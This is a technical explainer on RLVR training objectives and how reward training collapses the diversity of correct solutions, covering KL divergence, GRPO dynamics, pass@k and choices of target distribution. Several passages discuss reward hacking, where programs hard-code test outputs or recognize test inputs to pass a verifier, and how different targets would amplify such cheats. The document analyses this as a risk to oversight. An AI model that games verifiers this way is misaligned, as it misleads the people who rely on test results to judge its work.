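# Training objectives that preserve diversity among correct solutions

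## Correct solutions, verifiers and the reference model conditioned on success

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics with a known result, code with unit tests, or formal proofs. It makes models more accurate but also tends to make them repetitive. A model that could solve a problem in four ways before RLVR may afterwards solve it more reliably, but in only one way. Researchers have proposed many training objectives meant to gain the accuracy without losing the alternative solutions. Comparing these objectives requires a definition of keeping the alternatives. One candidate is to remove the wrong answers from the model's pre-RLVR output distribution and keep the correct ones in their original proportions.

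### Responses, solutions and correct mass

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Asking the model the same question twice draws two samples from this distribution. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before reinforcement learning. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the model being trained, which starts as a copy of the reference. A verifier is a program $v(x,y)$ that returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

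Two correct responses may differ only in wording, so counting solutions requires a rule for when two responses count as the same solution. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) groups correct responses into solution modes. In its graph-coloring tasks, each valid coloring is a mode. In its arithmetic puzzles, the final number is fixed and each way of reaching it is a mode.

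Suppose a prompt has four correct strategies, A, B, C and D, which the reference model uses with probabilities 0.20, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02. It gives wrong answers with the remaining probability of 0.60. The model's correct mass, the total probability of a right answer, is 0.40. Dividing each strategy's probability by this mass gives correct shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) separates the same two quantities and observes that RLVR optimizes the mass but does not constrain the shares.

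### RLVR and GRPO

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which took the usual objective for training on human preferences and put a verification function where the learned reward model had been:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[v(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the policy's correct mass. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, weighted by the coefficient $\beta$.

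The common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, it samples a group of responses (64 per question in that paper) and scores them. It then computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of tokens in responses with positive advantage and lowers it for those with negative advantage, while a clipping rule discourages large changes in one update and a KL term keeps the policy near the reference. Because GRPO takes its baseline from the group, it doesn't need the second network, about as large as the policy, that the older algorithm PPO uses to estimate one. Suppose four of ten samples on the four-strategy prompt are correct. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.49, so each correct response has an advantage of about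 +1.22, whether it uses strategy A or D, and each wrong one has about −0.82. If all ten are correct, every advantage is zero.

### KL divergence in two directions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because it averages over samples from the first distribution only. When a policy is supposed to match a target, reverse KL means $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{target})$, averaged over the policy's samples, and forward KL means $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{policy})$, averaged over the target's.

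The choice between reverse and forward KL matters a great deal for diversity. Suppose the target gives solutions A, B, C and D shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and a policy puts 0.97 on A and 0.01 on each of the others. Its reverse KL is 0.57 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) and its forward KL is 1.18. If the policy drops B, C and D completely, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, but forward KL becomes infinite because the target still produces solutions to which the policy gives no probability. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard labels "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mass-covering" for forward KL.

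The comparison is the opposite for wrong answers. If the target assigns them zero probability and the policy assigns them any probability, reverse KL is infinite, while forward KL stays finite as long as the policy covers everything in the target.

### Pass@k

The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. For a prompt with correct mass $P$, it equals $1-(1-P)^k$. On the four-strategy prompt, the reference model's pass@1 is 0.40, pass@4 is 0.87 and pass@8 is 0.98.

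In practice nobody knows $P$. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, OpenAI's paper on its Codex models, gave the estimator now in general use. Draw $n \geq k$ responses (they used 200), count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ responses contains no correct one. Each such subset is a fair sample of $k$ attempts, so the estimate is right on average. Substituting the observed success rate $c/n$ for $P$ in $1-(1-P)^k$ gives a biased estimate. Because $(1-P)^k$ is convex, noise in the observed rate raises its average, which makes this estimate too low on average. With ten samples and four correct, the substitution gives a pass@4 of 0.87, while the unbiased estimator gives 0.93.

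The formula depends only on the correct mass, not on how it is divided among strategies. A policy that puts 0.40 on strategy A and 0.60 on wrong answers has the same pass@k as the reference model on this prompt, for every $k$. In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) trained models to turn questions into database queries. Two of their training methods reached similar pass@128 scores on the same benchmark, 73.7% and 74.8%, but the first produced 6.2 distinct correct strategies per question and the second produced 9.1.

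### Conditioning the reference on success

The success-conditioned reference is the reference model's distribution given that the response is correct:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, v(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, v(x,y)$$

Conditioning the reference model on success removes the responses the verifier marks wrong and divides the probabilities of the rest by the reference's correct mass $Z$, so that they sum to one. On the four-strategy prompt, this gives A 0.50, B 0.30, C 0.15 and D 0.05. A is still ten times as likely as D. The relative probabilities of different wordings of one strategy also stay the same, so the definition doesn't need a rule for what counts as a separate solution.

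Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this distribution the filtered model and gives a short proof that, among all distributions that are always correct, it is the closest to the reference. Let $q$ be any distribution that never gives a wrong answer. On correct responses $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = Z\,p^*(y)$, and substituting that into the definition of KL gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*) + \log \frac{1}{Z}$$

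The last term does not depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q = p^*$, so the success-conditioned reference is the unique minimizer. Perfect accuracy therefore requires a KL divergence from the reference of at least $-\log Z$. This minimum is 0.92 nats on the four-strategy prompt and 6.9 nats on a harder prompt that the reference solves once in a thousand tries.

| Always-correct policy | Shares of A, B, C, D | KL from the reference (nats) |
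|---|---|---|
| Success-conditioned reference | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Equal shares | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.23 |
| Only A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.61 |
| Only D | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3.91 |

Every row has an expected reward of exactly 1, so reward alone gives no reason to prefer one. Closeness to the reference is one way to choose, though some researchers prefer equal shares. The direction of the divergence also matters. With the arguments swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, q)$ is infinite for every row because $q$ assigns zero probability to wrong answers that the reference sometimes gives, so no policy would be closest.

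A language model picks tokens one at a time, and Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defines the conditioned policy at that level, as the probability of the next token given the text so far and given that the finished response succeeds. By Bayes' rule, this is the reference's probability for the token, multiplied by the chance of success after choosing it and divided by the chance of success before. An opening that cuts the reference's chance of success from 40% to 10% becomes a quarter as likely. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole response cancels the intermediate chances of success and leaves the formula for $p^*$. Sampling from the conditioned policy in effect requires knowing, at every token, how likely the reference would be to finish correctly from there. Fine-tuning on the reference's successful responses, a common training step, is an attempt to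 learn this.

Both the set of correct solutions and the target distribution depend on the verifier, which can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the two error rates separately. On the four-strategy prompt, a verifier that could not parse D's format would remove D from the target. A verifier that accepted a wrong answer with probability 0.10 under the reference model would give that answer a share of 0.20 in the target, more than C gets.

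The idea predates RLVR. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) aimed to make GPT-2 meet constraints, such as every text being about sports or half of the texts mentioning a female character, while staying as close as possible to the original model in KL. For constraints that every text must meet, they showed that the solution is the original model's distribution multiplied by an indicator, 1 for texts that meet the constraint and 0 for the rest, and then normalized. The equation in the proof above is a case of what they call the Pythagorean identity. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) connected this approach, called distribution matching, to ordinary practice by showing that maximizing reward under a KL penalty amounts to minimizing reverse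 KL to a target that the reward and $\beta$ jointly determine. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the same target as a posterior, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Kruszewski and colleagues used the verifier as the constraint and trained a theorem prover toward the resulting distribution.

### Why keep several correct solutions

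Someone who samples one response and accepts any correct answer gains nothing from preserving the relative probabilities of the correct solutions. The reasons to preserve them apply in other situations.

Repeated sampling on hard problems is the most studied technique that needs varied candidates. Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Variety contributed to this gain. For one of their smaller models, the best sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. The gain also depended on being able to recognize the right answer. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when unit tests selected the answer from a hundred samples, but 44.5% when the selection was based on the model's average token probability. *Locked at the Entrance, Open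 Inside* (2026) adds majority voting over answers and verifier-guided tree search to the techniques that need varied candidates.

Collapse onto A would not lower pass@k on the four-strategy prompt, but it would on prompts that need another strategy. Suppose only strategy C solves a harder problem. A policy that still tries C 15% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it within twenty attempts, while a policy that tries C once in a thousand attempts has a 2% chance. Kruszewski and colleagues give this as their reason for working on formal proofs, where rare derivations may be the only ones that prove the harder theorems.

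Drawing many samples from a model can yield few distinct solutions. *GuidedSampling* (2025) reports that the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 2.75 different concepts across 100 candidate solutions to a coding problem. Stronger models can produce even less variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 128 graph-coloring problems, eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to each problem contained an average of only 1.16 distinct colorings. They tested only the finished model, so they could not determine which stage of training caused the low variety.

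Users may also want a choice of solutions, especially when the request is ambiguous. "Employees of a department" can mean the people who work there now or everyone who ever has. Moussa and colleagues tested their models on questions with two valid readings and counted how often 128 samples included a correct query for each reading. The model did this on 37.0% of questions before reinforcement learning, and on 14.2% after training with the best of the four existing methods they compared, which included GRPO. Correct solutions can also differ in how much computation they need, which a verifier can't detect if it checks only the output.

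Alternative solutions are also useful as fallbacks, because a correct solution can stop working. For example, a program may call a library function that the next release removes, or a plan may depend on a supplier that later closes. If a policy puts all its probability on that one solution, sampling again returns the same broken answer.

The last reason matters to anyone who has to vouch for the trained model. If training produced the success-conditioned reference, they could predict the new model's behavior without training it, by sampling from the reference, running the verifier and examining the samples that pass. On the four-strategy prompt, about 400 of a thousand samples would pass and some 60 of those would use C, so the predicted share of C is 15%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an alignment report, similarly interprets KL-penalized training as an approximate update of the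 pretrained model on the reward. The same method also predicts how often the model would produce unwelcome solutions that pass the verifier. If one in a thousand of the reference's passing programs hard-codes the expected test outputs, the success-conditioned reference does so at the same rate, and a few thousand filtered samples would probably reveal it. After collapse, the rate could be zero or close to 100%, and the filtered samples would not show which. This is a practical worry because Moussa and colleagues saw trained models settle on approaches that the original model had rarely used.

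## How ordinary reward training drops correct solutions

Without a KL penalty, the RLVR objective is the policy's correct mass, $P$. Some well-known training recipes omit the penalty, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Collapse also occurs with a KL penalty, but its cause is easiest to see without one.

### Every split of the correct mass earns the same reward

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, by Lochab, Li and Zhang, proves that all policies that are always correct earn the same expected reward. Before training reaches perfect accuracy, policies that are equally accurate also earn the same expected reward. On the four-strategy prompt, for example, moving 0.05 of probability from B to A leaves the total probability of a correct solution at 0.40. The objective therefore favors neither collapse nor variety, and the final probability of each correct strategy depends on how training reaches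 high accuracy.

### Why the most common solution gains the most

The simplest model of training gives each solution $i$ its own adjustable number, a logit $z_i$, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to its effect on the correct mass. A small increase in $z_i$ raises $\pi_i$ at the rate $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and lowers every other $\pi_k$ at the rate $\pi_i\pi_k$. Adding up the effects on the correct solutions gives

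$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - P)$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The term in brackets is the advantage, so each logit changes by the solution's probability times its advantage. The probability appears because the policy learns from its own samples. A solution that it produces twice as often contributes twice as many updates.

On the four-strategy prompt, every correct solution has an advantage of 0.60. With a learning rate of 1, the first step raises A's logit by 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.120 and B's by 0.12 × 0.60 = 0.072. The log of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so $\log(\pi_A/\pi_B)$ grows by 0.048, and A goes from 1.67 times as likely as B to 1.75 times. The next step adds more, about 0.054, because A's lead is larger.

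Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this law for any two outcomes and any rewards. For two correct solutions it reduces to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = (1-P)\,(\pi_i - \pi_j)$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $i$ is the more common solution. The factor $1-P$ slows the drift as accuracy approaches 100%, but the drift never reverses.

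For very small steps, we can calculate the whole path. Dividing A's logit equation by B's gives $dz_A/dz_B = e^{z_A}/e^{z_B}$, so $e^{-z_A} - e^{-z_B}$ stays constant during training. The sum of all the logits also stays constant, because the average advantage is zero. These two facts determine the shares at every level of accuracy. The table assumes that the reference model's 0.60 probability of a wrong answer is spread over sixty different answers with 0.01 each.

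| Correct mass | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Share of D | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (start) | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 0.60 | 66% | 23% | 9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.90 | 92% | 6% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

D loses probability from the first step, even though the verifier accepts it every time, because its logit rises more slowly than the others. A's share also depends on how many wrong answers there are. If one wrong answer held all 0.60, A's share at 99% accuracy would be 83%. The logit of a single common wrong answer falls quickly. With sixty rare ones, the logits barely move, so almost all the gain in accuracy has to come from A's rising logit.

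Changing how an algorithm scales its advantages does not prevent this. d'Aliberti and colleagues analyzed Dr. GRPO, which leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward. In both cases, the expected update is the gradient above multiplied by a positive number that depends only on the correct mass and the group size. The multiplier changes the speed of training but not its path, which ends with all the probability on whichever correct solution was most common at the start. The same argument applies to GRPO's own scaling, because all correct responses in a group get the same advantage. These results do not account for clipping, optimizer details or the network weights that solutions share.

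A solution may start with an advantage unrelated to its quality. Sinha and colleagues built a grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. An agent trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to the 35-path destination almost every time, despite a bonus for randomness. In a language model, a strategy that can be phrased in many ways could have a similar advantage.

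### Rare solutions drop out of the samples

Real training estimates the gradient from a small group of responses. As with pass@k, a solution with probability $\pi$ appears at least once in a group of $G$ with probability $1-(1-\pi)^G$, which is close to $G\pi$ when $\pi$ is much smaller than $1/G$. At its starting probability of 0.02, D appears in 28% of groups of 16. At its probability in the last row of the table, it appears in fewer than 1%. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained with groups of 16 and went through the prompts eight times, so each prompt got 128 responses. At that final probability, D would have about a 5% chance of appearing among them.

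When D is missing from a group, its logit doesn't change while the logits of the sampled correct solutions rise, so D's share shrinks. When D does appear, one sample of it counts as much as one sample of A, so its average signal is small only because it rarely appears. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* calls the loss of a solution irreversible at this stage. That claim is too strong for a language model, because training on other prompts also changes the probabilities on this one and could bring D back.

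Sampling somewhat more does not seem to help much. When d'Aliberti and colleagues enlarged the groups in their Dr. GRPO runs from 16 to 24, the chance that two correct answers to a prompt belonged to different solution modes went from 0.4% to 0.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Using the extra samples to train for twelve passes instead of eight raised it only to 1.3%. High accuracy also removes the opportunity to recover lost modes, because a group with no wrong answers has zero advantages. When a model puts 0.99 of its probability on correct answers, 85% of groups of 16 have no wrong answers.

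### A toy experiment in which every probability is visible

Lochab, Li and Zhang tested this account on a softmax policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, using three starting ratios among the correct outputs and five random seeds for each.

When the three correct outputs started with probabilities in a 4:2:1 ratio, the most common one ended with the largest share in all five runs. The entropy of the correct shares, which is highest when they are equal, fell to about 16% of its maximum, roughly what shares of 96%, 3% and 1% would give. With a starting ratio of 1.5:1.2:1, the initially most common output again ended with the largest share every time, and the entropy fell to 32% of its maximum. The total probability of correct outputs stayed high throughout.

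When the correct outputs start with equal probabilities, the expected drift is zero, so the formula alone predicts no collapse. All five runs collapsed anyway, three onto one output and one onto each of the others. A random batch rarely contains equal numbers of each correct output. Whichever output is ahead gets a larger update, which makes it more common in the next batch, and the drift then widens its lead. Starting from a balanced model would therefore not prevent collapse under this training method.

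### An update rule that keeps the ratios

The factor $\pi_i$ in the logit update comes from following the ordinary gradient. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its logits. It is a direction $d$ that satisfies $Fd = \nabla P$, where $\nabla P$ is the ordinary gradient and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which for a softmax is $F = \mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^{\top}$.

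The vector of advantages $a$, with entries $a_i = r_i - P$, is such a direction. The $i$-th entry of $Fa$ is $\pi_i\,(a_i - \sum_k \pi_k a_k)$. The average advantage $\sum_k \pi_k a_k$ is zero, so this equals $\pi_i a_i$, the ordinary gradient. The natural gradient therefore changes each logit in proportion to its advantage, without the factor $\pi_i$. Adding the same constant to every entry of $a$ also satisfies the equation but doesn't affect the probabilities. On the four-strategy prompt, the logits of A, B, C and D all rise by 0.60 times the learning rate, so the ratios between their probabilities do not change.

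Multiplicative updates lead to the same result. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, which leaves the ratios between correct responses intact. Suppose that each training step instead penalizes distance from the current policy $\pi_t$, with weight $1/\eta$. The best next policy is then

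$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, v(x,y)}$$

Each step multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor and that of every wrong response by a smaller one. After $n$ steps from the reference model, the odds of a correct answer have grown by a factor of $e^{n\eta}$. On the four-strategy prompt with $\eta = 1$, five steps raise the total probability of correct responses from 0.40 to 0.99, and the four strategies still make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of that total. As training continues, wrong answers disappear and the policy approaches the reference model conditioned on success.

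Starting from the same model with the same reward, the ordinary gradient gave A a share of 99.2% at the same accuracy. Collapse therefore depends on the update rule as well as the reward. Sinha and colleagues' proof covers the ordinary gradient on softmax logits, so it does not support their broader claim that collapse is inevitable regardless of the optimization algorithm. They also write in their abstract that the log-ratio of two outcomes changes linearly with the difference in their rewards. That is the law for the natural gradient, and it implies that the ratio between two equally rewarded solutions stays fixed.

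The exception is hard to apply to a language model. The multiplicative update requires adjusting the probability of every possible response, and the Fisher matrix of a network with billions of weights is too large to invert. Estimating the natural gradient from samples would give an update that is right on average but erratic from step to step, because one sample of D would have to count ten times as much as one sample of A, and 72% of groups of 16 would contain no D. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* describes one attempt to approximate the same goal, a 2026 method called LAD that replaces expected advantage with a divergence meant to preserve the previous policy's proportions.

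### Evidence from language models

The most direct evidence comes from counting a model's distinct kinds of solution before and after training. d'Aliberti and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-3B, using three RLVR algorithms on five kinds of task. Diversity among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

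Most other studies rely on pass@k, which depends only on the correct mass. In the softmax model above, the correct mass of every prompt rises during training, so pass@k could never fall. But a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so if training on easier problems makes strategy C rare everywhere, the model may stop solving the problems that need C. A trained model that scores below its reference at large $k$ has lost access to some correct solutions, although the score doesn't show which ones.

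Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The trained models scored higher at $k=1$ on the mathematics benchmarks, but the reference models overtook them on every benchmark as $k$ increased. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter reference model led by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$. To check whether lucky guesses explained this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The reference model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

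In their own training runs, which had no KL penalty, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly, but the reference model still had higher pass@$k$ at large $k$. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the reference's did not close the gap either. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar pass@1 and pass@256, which is consistent with the calculation in which rescaling the advantages changes only the speed of training.

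An average can hide which problems a model gains and loses. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares models question by question, mostly with thousands of attempts each. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, solved 48 questions that its reference model had not, but failed on 175 that the reference model had solved. Two identical models would differ on some questions by chance, but about equally in each direction, so an imbalance this large indicates a real loss. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost 23 questions and gained 16, a difference that chance could explain.

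Wu and colleagues' results include clear reversals as well as an exception:

| Trained model and benchmark | Attempts | Reference | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, leg-counting puzzles | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| ProRL-1.5B, leg-counting puzzles | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| ProRL-1.5B-v1, AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-1.5B with DAPO, OlympiadBench | 256 | 88.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, Minerva | 256 | 63.2% | 55.2% |
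| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, AIME 2025 | 256 | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so the differences in those two rows amount to three problems and two. The OlympiadBench and Minerva results are stronger evidence because they are based on hundreds of questions. They also involve DAPO, whose standard recipe has no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning of the same Qwen model on the same dataset raised its Minerva score to 66.9%, so the loss was avoidable with that model and dataset.

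Reward training doesn't always reduce coverage. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems on one attempt, compared with 12% for its reference model, and both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

Yue and colleagues reported that the AIME 2024 problems their trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those its reference could solve. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Skywork-OR1-Math-7B with the model its reinforcement learning started from, giving each 640 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning did not improve pass@k and reduced the variety of answers, but the model gained the ability to solve some problems and lost the ability to solve others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning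 Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the broader conclusion of Yue and colleagues, arguing that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond what its reference can do. Such gains would not rule out collapse, since a model can learn to solve new problems while losing alternative solutions to old ones.

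## Choosing a target spread and measuring the distance to it

Anyone who says that a model has lost diversity has some target in mind for how it should have divided its probability among correct solutions. The verifier cannot provide that target, because it gives every correct solution the same score. Kruszewski and colleagues encourage developers to be open about which target distribution they choose, for accountability and clarity. The main candidates are the reference model's proportions, an equal share for every correct solution, and coverage, which requires only that no correct solution becomes too rare to find.

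### Three targets

Reference proportions are the strategies' shares in the success-conditioned reference, which are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 on the four-strategy prompt. The best argument for them is that the reference model contains information the verifier lacks. A strategy may be common in human writing because it is easier to follow or works on more problems, and a mark of 1 or 0 gives no reason to change its share. The target's weakness is that it is only as varied as the reference. If the reference uses strategy A for 99.9% of its correct answers, so does the target, even if strategy B is just as good and only appeared less often in the training data.

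*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* proves that equal shares keep the most probability on correct solutions in the worst case when a change in the world disables up to $s$ of the $m$ correct solutions. An always-correct policy does worst when it loses its $s$ most common solutions. Together these hold at least $s/m$ of the probability, because their average share cannot be below the overall average of $1/m$. They hold exactly $s/m$ only if all the shares are equal. Equal shares therefore keep $1 - s/m$ in the worst case, and every other policy keeps less. If one of the four strategies stops working, equal shares keep at least 75% of the probability on correct solutions, while reference proportions may keep only 50% and a policy that always uses A may keep nothing.

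The guarantee covers only the worst case. If each strategy is equally likely to be the one that fails, every always-correct policy keeps 75% on average. This includes the policy that always uses A, which keeps everything in three cases out of four and nothing in the fourth. If common strategies are common because they are robust, reference proportions do better on average than equal shares.

The same paper gives a second argument, which adds an entropy bonus, $\tau H(\pi)$, to the reward. It states that the equal-share policy is the unique optimum for every sufficiently small $\tau$, but this is true only in the limit as $\tau \to 0$. The exact optimum is proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, which gives all correct answers equal probability but still gives each wrong answer $e^{-1/\tau}$ times the probability of a correct one. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$,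 with a uniform distribution in place of the reference model. Conditioning on success would therefore give equal shares if the reference model chose its responses uniformly at random. The choice between the two targets depends on whether the reference model's relative probabilities for correct solutions are worth keeping.

Coverage suits someone who can draw many samples and check them all, because each solution then only has to appear once. A solution needs a probability of about $3/k$ to have a 95% chance of appearing within $k$ samples, or 0.03 for a hundred samples. The rest of the probability can go to whichever solution is shortest or takes the least compute to run. For example, a policy meets a floor of 1% if it gives A a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01.

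Such a policy offers little protection to someone who draws only a few samples. d'Aliberti and colleagues test this kind of protection by removing an option, such as a color or an ingredient, from a task and checking whether any of four correct answers still works. If A stopped working on the four-strategy prompt, four sampled correct answers would include an alternative 99.6% of the time under equal shares, 94% under reference proportions and 11% under the 1% floor. A floor also limits how many solutions it can protect, since probabilities sum to one and at most a hundred solutions can each have 1%.

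### When a wrong solution passes the verifier

Suppose D is a cheat that the verifier passes, such as a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored outputs. Cheats then make up 5% of the trained model's answers under reference proportions and 25% under equal shares. Coverage guarantees D its minimum probability, and D's probability can rise until only the other solutions' minimums are left.

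The gap widens if the counting rule treats several versions of the cheat as different solutions. If ten versions together have the reference probability of D, cheats still make up 5% of answers under reference proportions. Under equal shares they make up 77%, because the probability is split evenly among three honest strategies and ten cheats.

Equal shares are safer if the cheat is the most common solution, A, because they give it 25% where reference proportions give it 50%. But a developer who reads a few of the reference model's passing answers will notice a cheat that accounts for half of them, and can then repair the verifier. A cheat that accounts for one passing answer in a thousand is much harder to find, and equal shares would make it as common as every other solution. This is a strong reason to prefer reference proportions whenever the verifier may have undiscovered flaws.

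Cheats also distort measurements of diversity, because a new way to fool the verifier looks like a new solution. To address this, Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, count distinct strategies only among responses whose final answer the verifier accepts and whose reasoning is valid. A judge model, which they checked against human labels, decides whether the reasoning is valid. Even a valid alternative may be undesirable, and d'Aliberti and colleagues recommend reporting the risks and costs of solutions alongside their number.

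### What counts as one solution

The examples so far treat a strategy as one solution, but the unit could also be the exact token sequence or the final answer. With token sequences, two proofs that differ by a comma are different solutions, so a model can look very diverse while repeating one idea. If the unit is the final answer, a mathematics problem with one correct number has only one solution, so collapse among correct solutions can't be detected. People usually care about strategies, but they are the hardest unit to define.

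Equal shares depend heavily on this choice. Splitting A into two variants that count separately raises its combined share from 25% to 40%. Equal shares over token sequences would be useless because long texts vastly outnumber short ones, so nearly all the probability would go to correct answers with pages of padding. Reference proportions avoid this problem because they don't depend on a grouping rule.

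Measuring diversity among strategies requires a grouping rule even if the target does not. Researchers use several:

- An executable check runs each answer and groups answers by what they do. It is cheap and ignores wording, but someone has to design the task so that the check is possible.
- Equation overlap compares the equations in two solutions, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* does when it reports diversity at the level of equations. Rearranged algebra can make one method look like two.
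- Embeddings turn each response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. Someone must choose the distance at which two responses become different solutions, and a change of style can also move a text.
- A judge model reads the responses and decides which share a strategy. This works on ordinary written reasoning, but it costs an additional model call and the result depends on the judge. Yu and colleagues had people audit their grouping for this reason.

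Formal proofs make it possible to measure variety without a judge. Kruszewski and colleagues generated 256 attempts at each problem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They measured how evenly the attempts used different tactics (commands that transform what remains to be proved) and premises (earlier theorems). On their index, which runs from 0 to 1, the variety of premises fell from 0.88 to 0.67 after training with a version of GRPO. The index also counts variety within a single proof, so a model that wrote the same proof 256 times would score 0.9 if the proof used ten premises equally often.

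Even an executable check requires deciding which differences matter. In one of d'Aliberti and colleagues' tasks, a program must return a divisor of each number it receives. Counting 3 and 6 as the same choice for 18, because 3 × 6 = 18, removes much of the apparent diversity. On the second difficulty level, this change cut the gap between two training methods from 0.43 distinct solutions per eight samples to 0.08.

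### Pairwise diversity and the effective number of modes

Pass@k equals 1 for every always-correct policy, whatever its shares, so it doesn't distinguish the three targets. The number of distinct correct solutions among $k$ samples isn't a reliable measure of diversity either, because it also rises with accuracy. Suppose training changes the probabilities of strategies A, B, C and D from 0.20, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02 to 0.72, 0.20, 0.025 and 0.005. The expected number of distinct correct strategies in eight samples rises from 2.01 to 2.05, although C and D have become much rarer.

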